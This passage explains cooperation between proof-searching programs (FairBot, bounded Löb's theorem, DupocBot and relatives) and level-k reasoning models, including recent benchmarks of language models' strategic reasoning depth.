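No single design suits every opponent, so a program that can cooperate with several designs is useful. Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, whereas a grounded bot only has to run the network.

These compatibility results apply only to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players can easily see which outcome to aim for. Suppose two players adapt the grounded bot to the Battle of the Sexes, with an ε of 0.05, but one makes *a* the outright move and the other makes it *b*. Each real program plays whichever move ended its own chain. Since the two chains are independent, the players choose the same option only about half the time.

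## Cooperation by bounded proof search

A grounded bot predicts its opponent's move by running the opponent's program. FairBot instead searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although you might expect both to defect because each seems to be waiting for the other. Their cooperation follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

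### Löb's theorem

Let □*p* mean that *p* has a proof in some fixed system of axioms, such as Peano Arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove □*p* → *p* ("if *p* has a proof, then *p* is true"), it can also prove *p*.

A consistent system cannot prove □*p* → *p* for every statement *p*, even though this means only that its proofs are reliable. If *p* is "0 = 1", a proof of □*p* → *p* would amount to a proof that the system never proves 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, the system would then prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

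The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Critch and colleagues outline the proof in words for the case of two FairBots. Let Ψ be the sentence "If there is a proof of this sentence, then *p*", so that Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → *p*. A standard result in logic guarantees that such a sentence exists. Assume that the system can prove □*p* → *p*.

1. If Ψ has a proof, the system can check that proof, and so can also prove □Ψ. Ψ and □Ψ together give *p*. The system can follow this reasoning, so it proves □Ψ → □*p*.
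2. By assumption, it also proves □*p* → *p*. It therefore proves □Ψ → *p*.
3. This is exactly what Ψ says, so the system has now proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, the system can prove □Ψ, and step 2 then gives *p*.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Barasz and colleagues, who credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, give a derivation that works even if the two FairBots have different code. Let *A* be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and *B* be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". Peano Arithmetic can prove each of these lines:

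1. □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*. Each program's code says that it cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does.
2. (□*A* and □*B*) → (*A* and *B*). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*). Anyone with a proof of both statements can prove either one.
4. □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. *A* and *B*. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

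Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty this question, in a version with limited proofs, and around 95% predicted defection. Most expected an infinite regress, in which a proof that FairBot 1 cooperates would have to contain a proof that FairBot 2 cooperates, which would have to contain another proof about FairBot 1, and so on. The actual proof doesn't nest proofs in this way. Line 4 comes from reading the two programs, without knowing what either will do, and the rest of the proof uses the sentence Ψ and takes a fixed number of steps.

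Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are not symmetrical outcomes, because FairBot acts on a proof of cooperation and ignores a proof of defection. This is easy to miss, since it may seem equally consistent for both searches to fail and both programs to defect. A proof that both will cooperate makes them cooperate, which is the self-fulfilling property that Löb's theorem requires.

The two FairBots do not need the same axioms. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot using Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is *inconsistent* will cooperate with one that assumes Peano Arithmetic is consistent, because the derivation needs only axioms that both systems contain.

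### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although defecting would earn it 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect the extra payoff. PrudentBot cooperates if it can prove both of these statements, and otherwise defects:

- Its opponent cooperates with it. PrudentBot uses Peano Arithmetic for this proof.
- Its opponent defects against DefectBot. For this proof it uses PA+1, which is Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

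| Opponent | PrudentBot | Opponent's move | PrudentBot's payoff | FairBot's payoff against this opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | defects | cooperates | 3 | 2 |
| DefectBot | defects | defects | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | cooperates | cooperates | 2 | 2 |

CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with DefectBot. FairBot passes only because PrudentBot uses the stronger axioms for this test. Peano Arithmetic alone cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, or that PrudentBot does, so PrudentBot would defect against its own copy if it used Peano Arithmetic for both tests.

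Once FairBot has passed the second test, PrudentBot cooperates with it exactly when Peano Arithmetic proves that FairBot will cooperate. FairBot uses the same rule, so the proof that two FairBots cooperate also applies here.

PrudentBot needs some test of this kind. Barasz and colleagues study "modal agents", whose moves depend only on what they can prove about how their opponent treats them and certain simpler programs. They prove that if a modal agent never checks how its opponent treats a third program and cooperates with FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

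### Why the search needs a limit

FairBot and PrudentBot, as defined so far, are not real programs, because no program can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. A FairBot that searched through every possible proof for one that DefectBot cooperates would never stop searching, so it would never defect. Critch says in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* that this problem was his biggest complaint about the 2014 paper on FairBot. *New paper on bounded Löb and robust cooperation of bounded agents* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch then worked, reports that other readers also doubted whether the results would carry over to finite computations.

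The obvious fix is a proof budget, *k*, the maximum length in characters of the proofs the program will search. A bounded FairBot always stops, but Löb's theorem no longer applies to it directly. The theorem requires that FairBot cooperate if there is a proof of any length that its opponent cooperates, but the bounded version doesn't search proofs longer than *k*.

Barasz and colleagues had said that logicians already knew bounded versions of Löb's theorem that would fill the gap. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch found that the earlier work he knew of, by Pavel Pudlák, didn't quite apply, because a bounded FairBot's code refers to the length of the proofs about it.

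### Critch's bounded theorem

Critch (2016) proved a version that does apply, and published it in a logic journal as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem* (2019). Critch and colleagues restate the theorem in a slightly simplified form. Let □ₙ*p* mean "there is a proof of *p* with at most *n* characters", and let *p*[*k*] be a statement about programs with budget *k*. Suppose that

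- *f* is an increasing, computable function, and *f*(*k*) eventually stays above some constant multiple of log *k*, and
- for some number *k*₁, the system proves a single general statement: for every *k* above *k*₁, if *p*[*k*] has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*[*k*] is true.

Then there is a threshold *k*₂ such that the system proves that *p*[*k*] is true for every *k* above *k*₂.

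The logarithm comes from the number of digits needed to write *k*. The proof of Löb's theorem has the same number of steps whatever the budget, but in the bounded version those steps have to include *k*. Raising *k* from a million to a billion multiplies the budget by 1,000 and adds only three digits to *k*. A large enough budget can therefore fit the whole argument, including the part in which the system checks one of its own proofs.

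The theorem implies that two bounded FairBots with different code cooperate. Each has budget *k*, and *p*[*k*] is the statement that they both cooperate.

1. Suppose there is a proof of *p*[*k*] with at most *k*/2 characters.
2. A few more lines, say 200 characters, turn "both cooperate" into "the other program cooperates". The longer proof has at most *k*/2 + 200 characters, which is within budget if *k* is at least 400.
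3. Each program finds such a proof and cooperates, so *p*[*k*] is true.
4. The system can follow steps 1 to 3 without knowing the value of *k*, so it proves that for every *k* of at least 400, *p*[*k*] is true if it has a proof of at most *k*/2 characters. Since *k*/2 grows much faster than log *k*, the theorem applies, and both programs cooperate whenever *k* is above some threshold.

The argument does not depend on the two programs having the same text, so a stray space or a different programming language makes no difference. Two copies of the program are also in equilibrium. If its axioms are sound (they prove only true statements), a bounded FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so no opponent can get more than 2 from it.

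### Unequal budgets and the cost of searching

Critch reports that two bounded FairBots cooperate even if their budgets differ, as long as both budgets are above a certain threshold and each program's limit includes a small allowance for the size of its opponent's code. Without the allowance, a program with a budget of 1,000 characters could prove nothing about an opponent whose budget was a number with 2,000 random digits, because writing out the number would exceed the limit.

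Critch and colleagues describe a wider class of programs with which bounded FairBots cooperate. Roughly, it contains every program that always cooperates with opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify. If an opponent's code is too complex to analyse within the budget, a bounded FairBot defects, even if the opponent would cooperate.

If one budget is too small, neither program cooperates. Say one FairBot has a budget of 10 characters and the other a budget of a billion. The first cannot fit a useful proof into its budget, so it defects. The second searches for a proof that the first cooperates, which is false, so it finds none and defects too. Each gets 1 instead of 2. The larger budget protects the program that has it but cannot make up for the other program's small one.

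A short proof can be very hard to find. The example code in Critch and colleagues' paper goes through every string of printable characters in alphabetical order. There are 100 such characters, so even a budget of 50 characters allows about 10¹⁰⁰ strings. Oesterheld has argued that simulation is more efficient than proof search for this reason.

Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs start by checking the proof that they will cooperate, they finish in a tiny fraction of a second. The proof can come from an untrusted source because each program checks it, in time roughly proportional to its length. But somebody has to find the proof before the game and give it to both programs, which requires some of the prior agreement that FairBot was supposed to avoid. Critch and colleagues suggest that the search methods in existing proof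 software could find such proofs automatically, and conjecture that two bounded FairBots could run on an ordinary computer.

The gap between proof length and search length also explains why the step-counting argument, which applies to programs that run each other, does not apply to these programs. A bounded FairBot's full search takes exponentially many steps in *k*, but the length of the proof that it will cooperate grows only with log *k*. Each program can therefore prove the result of the other's search without repeating it.

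### Could the threshold be infinite in practice?

In *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, Stevens (2016) responded to an early version of Critch's paper. He accepted that the theorem might be true, but doubted that it applied to real programs. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic are true of the ordinary whole numbers, but also of other structures that contain "non-standard" numbers, each larger than every ordinary one, so a reasoner that uses only these axioms cannot rule those structures out. Stevens worried that the threshold might be a non-standard number. All real budgets would then be below it, and real FairBots might never cooperate.

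The objection wrongly assumes that the system proves that a threshold exists. In the formula that Stevens quotes, Critch proves this in ordinary mathematics, and the system then proves *p*[*k*] for every *k* above the threshold. Critch and colleagues, restating the published theorem, specify that the threshold is a natural number. A FairBot's search also doesn't depend on which structure its axioms describe, because it goes through a finite list of strings, and any proof on that list is an ordinary finite proof.

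A finite threshold may still be far too large to be useful, and nobody has calculated it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a collection of problems for mathematicians, lists finding an explicit threshold for two bounded FairBots as an open problem. It suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, and recording the smallest budget at which they cooperate.

The known bounds do not help much in estimating the threshold. Critch and colleagues assumed that a system can verify one of its own proofs in a second proof of proportional length. Duclaux and colleagues avoid this assumption by proving a weaker bound for a particular system, where the second proof's length grows at most like the sixteenth power of the first's. This bound is enough to show that a threshold exists, since *k* eventually outgrows any power of log *k*. But the sixteenth power of the number of binary digits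 in *k* exceeds *k* until *k* is above 3 × 10³². The true threshold could be much lower, because the sixteenth power is only an upper limit.

### When more reasoning destroys cooperation

Critch and colleagues call the bounded FairBot DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its mirror image, CupodBot, cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues prove that two CupodBots with large budgets defect against each other, even though CupodBot never defects against a cooperator. "Both defect" is now the self-fulfilling statement, because a short proof of it would make both programs defect.

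| Program | Two copies with a tiny budget | Two copies with a large budget |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | both defect | both cooperate |
| CupodBot | both cooperate | both defect |

Two CupodBots with a budget of 10 characters cooperate because neither can prove anything. Giving both of them more deductive power lowers their payoffs from 2 to 1. Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to organisations that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other. They advise an organisation to switch from policies like CupodBot's to policies like DupocBot's before it reveals its inner workings. The comparison with organisations is an analogy rather than a consequence of the theorem, since organisations do not search for formal proofs.

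The same kind of argument works for programs that toss coins. One such program cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. With large budgets, two copies of it both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 90% when *q* is 0.95.

CIMCIC, as Critch and colleagues call it, is a relative of FairBot that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate". Two CIMCICs also cooperate with each other, even though each makes its cooperation depend on the other's. This is because a short proof that both cooperate would prove the conditional statement that each is looking for. CIMCIC cooperates with DupocBot as well.

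Arguments like these are easy to get wrong. A program called DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues set an exercise about DIMCID and CooperateBot, which they marked as easy. Their answer was that both programs cooperate, since CooperateBot never defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this answer is wrong, and that DIMCID defects against every program if its budget is large enough.

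In logic, a statement of the form "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID will defect. Then "DIMCID cooperates" is false, so "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent will defect" is true whatever the opponent does, and it also has a short proof. DIMCID finds this proof and defects. A short proof that DIMCID will defect would therefore make it defect, and it follows from the bounded theorem that DIMCID does defect.

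Critch had already given this argument in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 2* for a program with the same rule and an unlimited search. He later reported that it also held for programs with limited searches. The 2022 exercise contradicted his own earlier result.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot with the same budget, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The two programs are identical except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped, so one would expect them to make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it would have to be the one that defects. Critch and colleagues could not prove this, because swapping the moves in the two programs does not swap them inside the proof checker. If the checker's language treated the two moves even slightly differently, a proof about one program might fit within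 the budget while the mirror-image proof about the other did not.

Duclaux and colleagues solve the problem by building a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. They call the argument transposition.

1. The system consists of Peano Arithmetic and two extra symbols, one for each move. A further axiom says that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without saying which is which. The mirror image of this axiom is also an axiom.
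2. Take any proof and exchange the two symbols throughout. The rules of logic and the axioms of arithmetic don't mention the symbols, and the extra axiom turns into its mirror image. The result is therefore a valid proof with exactly the same number of symbols.
3. A search for a statement therefore succeeds exactly when a search for its mirror image succeeds with the same budget.
4. DupocBot and CupodBot are mirror images, so they make opposite moves against each other.
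5. DupocBot cannot cooperate while CupodBot defects. DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates.

The hardest part is making the exchange also work on the names of programs. A proof in arithmetic can mention a program only by a code number, and exchanging the two symbols would leave an ordinary number unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues construct each program's name from the symbols themselves, so the exchange turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's.

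With the payoffs used earlier, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0 at every budget. The proof depends on the symmetrical system, so an ordinary one would need a different argument.

Duclaux and colleagues also formalized the whole theory in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. To trust the results, a reader needs to trust Lean and an existing library of mathematical logic, and to agree with ten definitions. In 2026, A. M. Berns wrote a separate Lean library that covers the programs with unlimited searches from the 2014 paper.

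The Lean proof strengthens the argument that two DupocBots cooperate. *Math for AI safety* had noted that one condition of Critch's theorem still had to be established for a specific proof system, and it calls the cooperation argument "repaired". Duclaux and colleagues have now proved both the bounded theorem and the cooperation of two identical DupocBots for one specific system, without any of the 2022 paper's efficiency assumptions.

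They also use the results to study which programs would spread in a population. They match eight programs at random, including DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot, and let those with above-average payoffs become more common. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation. DupocBot was the only survivor in some populations, but in most it coexisted with CooperateBot and a program that cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. DefectBot can invade a population made up only of CooperateBots, but none of the eight programs earns more against DupocBot than DupocBot earns against itself. Because the simulations include only eight hand-picked programs, they can only illustrate how DupocBot could spread.

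### Proving that a search will fail

A bounded program can often prove that a search will succeed, because it only has to exhibit the proof that the search would find. Proving that a search will *fail* is harder. Duclaux and colleagues show this with AntiBot, which searches for a proof, within budget *k*, that it will defect against its own copy. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

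If AntiBot found the proof, it would cooperate, and the proof would be of a false statement. A sound system has no such proofs, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. "AntiBot defects" is therefore true but has no proof of *k* characters or fewer, though anyone with enough time could confirm it by running the program.

This leaves some simple games undecided. CupodTrollBot cooperates with every program except CupodBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent *is* CupodBot, and cooperates when the search fails. It always cooperates against DupocBot, but to prove this, DupocBot has to prove within a budget of *k* that a search with budget *k* fails. If such a proof fits, both cooperate; otherwise, DupocBot defects and gets 3.

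Duclaux and colleagues link the answer to an open question about the length of proofs. For any number *n*, a sound system can prove that it has no contradiction of length *n* or less, since this only involves checking a finite list. Logicians know that any such proof must be at least as long as some small power of *n*, but they don't know whether one of about *n* symbols exists. If DupocBot can prove within its budget that CupodTrollBot cooperates, then a proof that short exists.

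The same question arises for PrudentBot. Its unlimited version uses stronger axioms to prove that FairBot's search fails against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues define a bounded PrudentBot that uses the same axioms and the same budget for both tests. If proofs of failure fit within the budget, it cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copy. If they don't, it defects against both, and each player gets 1. The extra test could therefore prevent PrudentBot from achieving the cooperation that the simpler DupocBot achieves.

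A program with a fallback plan faces a similar difficulty. Critch and colleagues add a third move to the Prisoner's Dilemma, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defecting. They ask for a program that tries first for mutual cooperation, then for mutual defection, and encroaches only if both fail. To prove that its opponent will fall back to mutual defection, the program may have to prove that an earlier search for cooperation failed.

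### One useful fact about a peer

Two DupocBots with equal budgets each correctly predict that the other will cooperate, although neither has a general method for predicting programs as powerful as itself. They can do this because each cooperates if it proves that the other will, so both make the prediction true.

The game between DupocBot and CupodBot shows the limit. Both programs have the same axioms, the same budget and full access to each other's code. CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot will defect, and DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot will cooperate. Both statements are true, but neither program finds its proof, so each plays its default move. DupocBot does better only because its default is to defect.

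DupocBot doesn't need to predict a contrarian either, meaning an opponent that runs DupocBot's code to the end and then does the opposite. If DupocBot found a proof that the contrarian would cooperate, DupocBot would cooperate, the contrarian would defect, and the proof would be wrong. DupocBot therefore finds no proof and defects, so the contrarian cooperates and DupocBot gets 3.

Proof search does not help both players in matching pennies, because no outcome is self-fulfilling for both. Suppose the Mismatcher plays tails if it can prove that the Matcher will play heads, and heads otherwise. The Matcher plays heads if it can prove that the Mismatcher will play heads, and tails otherwise. A proof that both will play heads would make the Mismatcher play tails, so Löb's theorem does not apply. Even with unlimited searches, neither finds a proof, so the Matcher plays tails, the Mismatcher plays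 heads, and the Mismatcher wins.

If only the Matcher's rule changes, so that it plays tails when it can prove that the Mismatcher will and heads otherwise, both proof searches fail again. Both coins show heads, and the Matcher wins. As with programs that stop reasoning at a fixed depth, the winner depends on an arbitrary choice by the programmers.

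## Level-k models: assuming the opponent reasons one step less

Behavioural economists use the term "level-k player" for a program that cuts off the regress at a fixed depth, like the ones in the opening example. A level-0 player doesn't reason about anyone else, and picks either at random or whichever option looks best on its own. A level-1 player believes that everyone else is at level 0 and plays the best response. A level-2 player believes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on.

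A level-*k* player can choose its move without access to its opponent's code, using only an assumption about what level 0 does and enough time for *k* best-response calculations. Economists use the model mainly to describe people, who often don't play the equilibrium of an unfamiliar game but deviate from it in systematic ways.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

The method goes back to experiments such as one Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-1 player expects the others to guess randomly, which gives an average of 50, and so picks 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone to pick 33.3 and picks 22.2, and a level-3 player picks 14.8. In the only equilibrium everyone picks 0, because 0 is the only number that equals two thirds of itself.

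In Nagel's experiment, the winner is the player whose guess is closest to two thirds of the average guess. People don't start at the equilibrium guess of zero. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives the average guess as 36.7, so a newcomer to the group would have done best by guessing about 24.5, two thirds of that average.

| Newcomer | Guess | Distance from the winning number |
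|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 50 (on average) | 26 |
| Level 1 | 33.3 | 9 |
| Level 2 | 22.2 | 2 |
| Level 3 | 14.8 | 10 |
| Equilibrium player | 0 | 24 |

A newcomer who had worked out the equilibrium would have done about as badly as one who guessed 50. Extra steps of reasoning help a player only until it is one step ahead of the people it faces.

Real groups contain people at several levels, and the cognitive hierarchy model allows for this by having a level-*k* player expect a mixture of all the levels below its own. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the levels follow a Poisson distribution with average λ, so the share of players at level *j* is proportional to λ^*j*/*j*!. Each player takes the shares of the levels below its own and scales them up to total 100%.

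If λ is 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. It therefore expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7. A level-3 player expects an average of about 35.9 and guesses 23.9, very close to the winning number in Nagel's experiment. In the ordinary level-k model, a level-3 player thinks everyone else is at level 2 and guesses 14.8, which is too low.

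### Two level-2 players

In 2012, Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published another game for measuring levels. Two players each request a whole number of dollars from 11 to 20 and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one dollar less than the other gets a $20 bonus. Someone who ignores the other player would obviously request 20, so a level-1 player requests 19, a level-2 player requests 18 and a level-3 player requests 17. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports that the most common request among Arad and Rubinstein's participants was 17.

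A single request of 17 doesn't prove that someone reasoned three steps, because an equilibrium player might request 17 too. In equilibrium, both players randomise, requesting 20 with probability 5%, 19 with 10%, 18 with 15%, 17 with 20%, and 16 and 15 with 25% each. The evidence for level-k thinking is that people request 17 most often, whereas equilibrium players would request 15 and 16 most often.

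The game also shows what happens when two players of the same level meet.

| Level of both players | Each expects the other to request | Each requests | Each expects to receive | Each receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 19 | 39 | 19 |
| 2 | 19 | 18 | 38 | 18 |
| 3 | 18 | 17 | 37 | 17 |
| 9 | 12 | 11 | 31 | 11 |

Two level-2 players each request $18 expecting the bonus, and neither gets it. Either could have received $37 by requesting $17, as a level-3 player would, but two level-3 players would receive only $17 each. Two players who never thought about each other would have received $20 each.

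A level-*k* player avoids an endless regress of each player modeling the other by assuming that its opponent reasons one step less, so it never considers an opponent at its own level. When two level-2 players meet, each is certain that the other is at level 1, and both are wrong. The cognitive hierarchy model also excludes peers, because it has the player assume a mixture of lower levels that stops at *k* − 1. Playing again wouldn't help under either model, because the player's prior lacks a "grain of truth" (it gives a peer zero probability), and updating can't raise a probability from zero.

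Assuming that an equal opponent reasons one step less is sometimes harmless. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every player above level 0 defects, so two level-2 players predict each other's moves correctly while underestimating each other's reasoning. In matching pennies, as the opening example showed, one of the two predictions is right by luck. The mistake hurts players in games where a peer's move differs from a weaker player's and the payoffs depend on the difference.

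A player that assumed the others reasoned as well as it does would have to look for a choice that is still a best response when everyone makes it. In the guessing game that choice is 0, and in the 11–20 game it is the randomised equilibrium. As the level rises, players' choices get ever closer to 0 in the guessing game but never settle in the 11–20 game. There, a level-10 player expects a request of 11, which it cannot undercut, so it goes back to requesting 20.

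### How a deeper opponent can exploit the gap

A player that can't imagine an opponent reasoning as deeply as itself can be manipulated by one that reasons more deeply. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, using a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money that way; otherwise, both get nothing.

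The receiver believes the sender is one of three simple types, none of which reasons about the receiver. One type makes random offers. The other two start with offers near zero and raise them after a refusal, as long as they can keep a minimum share, which is 10% for one type and 50% for the other. The receiver should refuse low offers from these two types to get higher ones. It should accept any offer from a random sender, because refusing doesn't affect later offers.

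A sender one level deeper can simulate all of this. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which the two self-interested types would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to offer 0.1 as 0.9, so the low offers don't look suspicious and the receiver keeps accepting them. On average, the sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected when its minimum share was 10%, and 70% more when it was 50%.

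The receiver updates its beliefs correctly throughout. It goes wrong because its prior leaves out any sender that models the receiver.

Alon and colleagues' defence is to have the receiver check whether any opponent it can imagine would behave like the one it faces. It runs two tests after every round:

- It simulates 200 sequences of offers from each type, compresses them with the file-compression program gzip, and compares the results with the real offers. A sender that repeats the same low offer produces a sequence that compresses unusually well.
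- It compares its total earnings with what each type would probably have given it by now.

The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either test. Once it has ruled out all three, it can tell that the offers come from something outside its model, but not what that is. It then refuses every offer for the rest of the game. In a zero-sum game it would switch to minimax, the fallback that Habryka also suggests for a weaker agent.

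Refusing everything hurts the receiver too, but the deeper sender can anticipate the refusal and has a reason to avoid it. In the simulations, the sender varied its offers more and paid enough to delay the alarm. The ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

The defence has serious drawbacks, and no setting was best against every sender. When the sender really was random, a false alarm was close to certain with strict settings, and its chance stayed below one half only with loose ones. Even fairly loose settings cut the receiver's average earnings from an expected 0.5 a round to about 0.4. Against the deceiver with the 10% minimum, the best settings doubled the 0.1 a round that a deceived receiver earns. Against the one with the 50% minimum, the alarm usually went off so early that the receiver earned less than 0.1 a round, although the sender also lost a good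 deal.

A deeper sender can also calculate exactly when the alarm will go off and take what it can before then. The tests detect any mismatch between the opponent's behavior and the receiver's expectations, so an honest opponent whose habits the receiver has misjudged can set off the alarm. A peer could too, because a level-*k* player's model excludes opponents who reason at its own level or higher. The player would then know that its beliefs were wrong but not how to correct them.

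### Why each level needs its own action

If a deeper reasoner can exploit a shallower one, it is useful to know how deeply language models reason. Liu and colleagues show that payoffs are a poor measure of this depth. In one example, a player predicts a random opponent perfectly and plays the best response, yet their payoff averages only 0.5 while the opponent's averages 3.

Researchers recorded the moves of six models over 30 rounds of each of 15 games and calculated which mixture of levels best fitted the moves. The models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all dated from around 2024. Their estimated average levels were between about 0.4 and 1.2.

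Estimates like these depend on which games the models play. A player that defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma could be at level 1 or level 50. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) finds a similar problem in a bargaining game that earlier researchers used. Two players claim items from a shared pool, and both get nothing if their claims total more than the pool. If there are ten items and a level-0 player claims seven, a level-1 player claims the other three. A level-2 player expects a claim of three and claims seven, the same as the level-0 player.

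Zhang and Sarkar therefore require that no two levels the test covers choose the same action. In a game with a finite number of actions, higher levels must eventually repeat an action chosen by a lower one, so each game can measure only up to a maximum depth. They built one new game and adapted three known ones to reach about ten levels.

| Game | Rules | Moves at levels 0, 1, 2, ... |
|---|---|---|
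| Modified 11–20 | Request 50 to 70; a bonus of 24 for requesting exactly 2 less than the other player, or 8 for exactly 1 less | 70, 68, 66, ..., 50 |
| All-pay auction | Bid 0 to 10 for a prize worth 12; both players pay their bids; a tie is worth 6 to each | 0, 1, 2, ..., 10 |
| Nash demand | Demand 1 to 20; both demands are good if they total 20 or less; otherwise the lower one earns 80% of its value and the other earns nothing | 20, 19, 18, ..., 11, 9 |
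| Ring 11–20 | Five players in a circle request 1 to 20; a bonus of 10 for exactly 3 less than the left neighbour, and 3 for exactly 7 more than the right one | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 |

In the first three games, a model could work out one or two levels, notice the pattern and extend it without reasoning further about the opponent. In the ring game, this shortcut gives the wrong answer at level 4. Subtracting 3 each time leads to a request of 8, which would earn only 18 even with its bonus. A request of 18 earns 21, because it is exactly 7 more than the neighbour's 11.

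### Ten levels of reasoning

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B against opponents from level 0 to level 9. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level. In the other, the model had to work out the level from 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Game | Told the level: exactly right | Told the level: within one step | From past moves: exactly right |
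|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49.0–91.0% | 95.5–99.5% | 80.5–90.5% |
| All-pay auction | 54.0–92.5% | 95.5–100% | 10.0–18.0% |
| Nash demand | 49.0–88.0% | 89.0–94.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41.1–86.7% | 80.6–98.3% | 55.0–65.6% |

When the models knew the opponent's level, they could follow chains of reasoning much longer than the four or so steps that earlier tests had looked for in people. Sonnet had the lowest exact score in every game. It usually calculated each best response correctly but stopped one step early once the required depth passed 4. The prompts also changed at that point, from describing the opponent in words to naming its level. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the new wording from the effect of greater depth, so Sonnet may have counted the named levels differently rather than reached a limit on how many steps it could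 follow.

Reasoning one step too few can leave a player worse off than ignoring the opponent. In the modified 11–20 game, a level-5 opponent requests 60, and the correct response of 58 earns 82. A player that stops one step early also requests 60 and earns 60, but would have earned 70 by ignoring the opponent.

Some of the low scores in the last column result from the scoring rather than from a failure to infer the opponent's level. Zhang and Sarkar generated the past moves with random errors, making better moves more likely, but counted a reply as correct only if it was the best one against an opponent that makes no errors. A model that reasonably allows for errors can therefore be marked wrong.

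In the all-pay auction, the formula that generated the moves has a level-4 opponent bid 4 about 63% of the time, 5 about 23% and 6 about 9%. Against this opponent, the "correct" bid of 5 earns 4.0 on average, while a bid of 6 earns 4.9. In the Nash demand game, the "correct" reply to a level-4 opponent is 15, which earns about 5.6, but a demand of 12 earns about 8.9. At the deepest level of the modified 11–20 game, the models requested 70 instead of the "correct" 50 in 64 of 80 trials, but 70 earns slightly more against the noisy opponent. The scores in these games therefore don't measure how well the models read their opponents.

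Models were more accurate in trials where their written reasoning described the opponent as thinking about the model's own choice. DeepSeek did this in 66% of trials and was right in 21% of those, compared with 10% of the others. This is only a correlation, and the models may have reasoned that way more often when the moves were easier to predict.

A model that can follow ten levels of reasoning still can't use them to predict an opponent that reasons equally well. Suppose two copies of a perfect player are each told that the other is at level 5. In the modified 11–20 game, both request 58 and expect to receive 82, but both receive 58. Knowing the opponent's level solves the problem only when that level is fixed and below one's own.

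### Recall or reasoning?

Language models have probably been trained on many of the papers published about games like these over several decades, so a model could give the right answer from memory. Researchers test for this by disguising a game or by changing its payoffs so that the published answer is no longer correct.

Small models often fail such tests. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, gave Qwen3.5-9B tables of random payoffs with no story or name. The model did well on textbook games, but even with four attempts at each random game, it came close to an equilibrium in only 34% of those with two moves per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Showing it three solved examples lowered the 34% to 10%. After it was trained on solved games with two or three moves, its success rate with five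 moves rose to 61%, so a model of this size can learn to calculate approximate equilibria.

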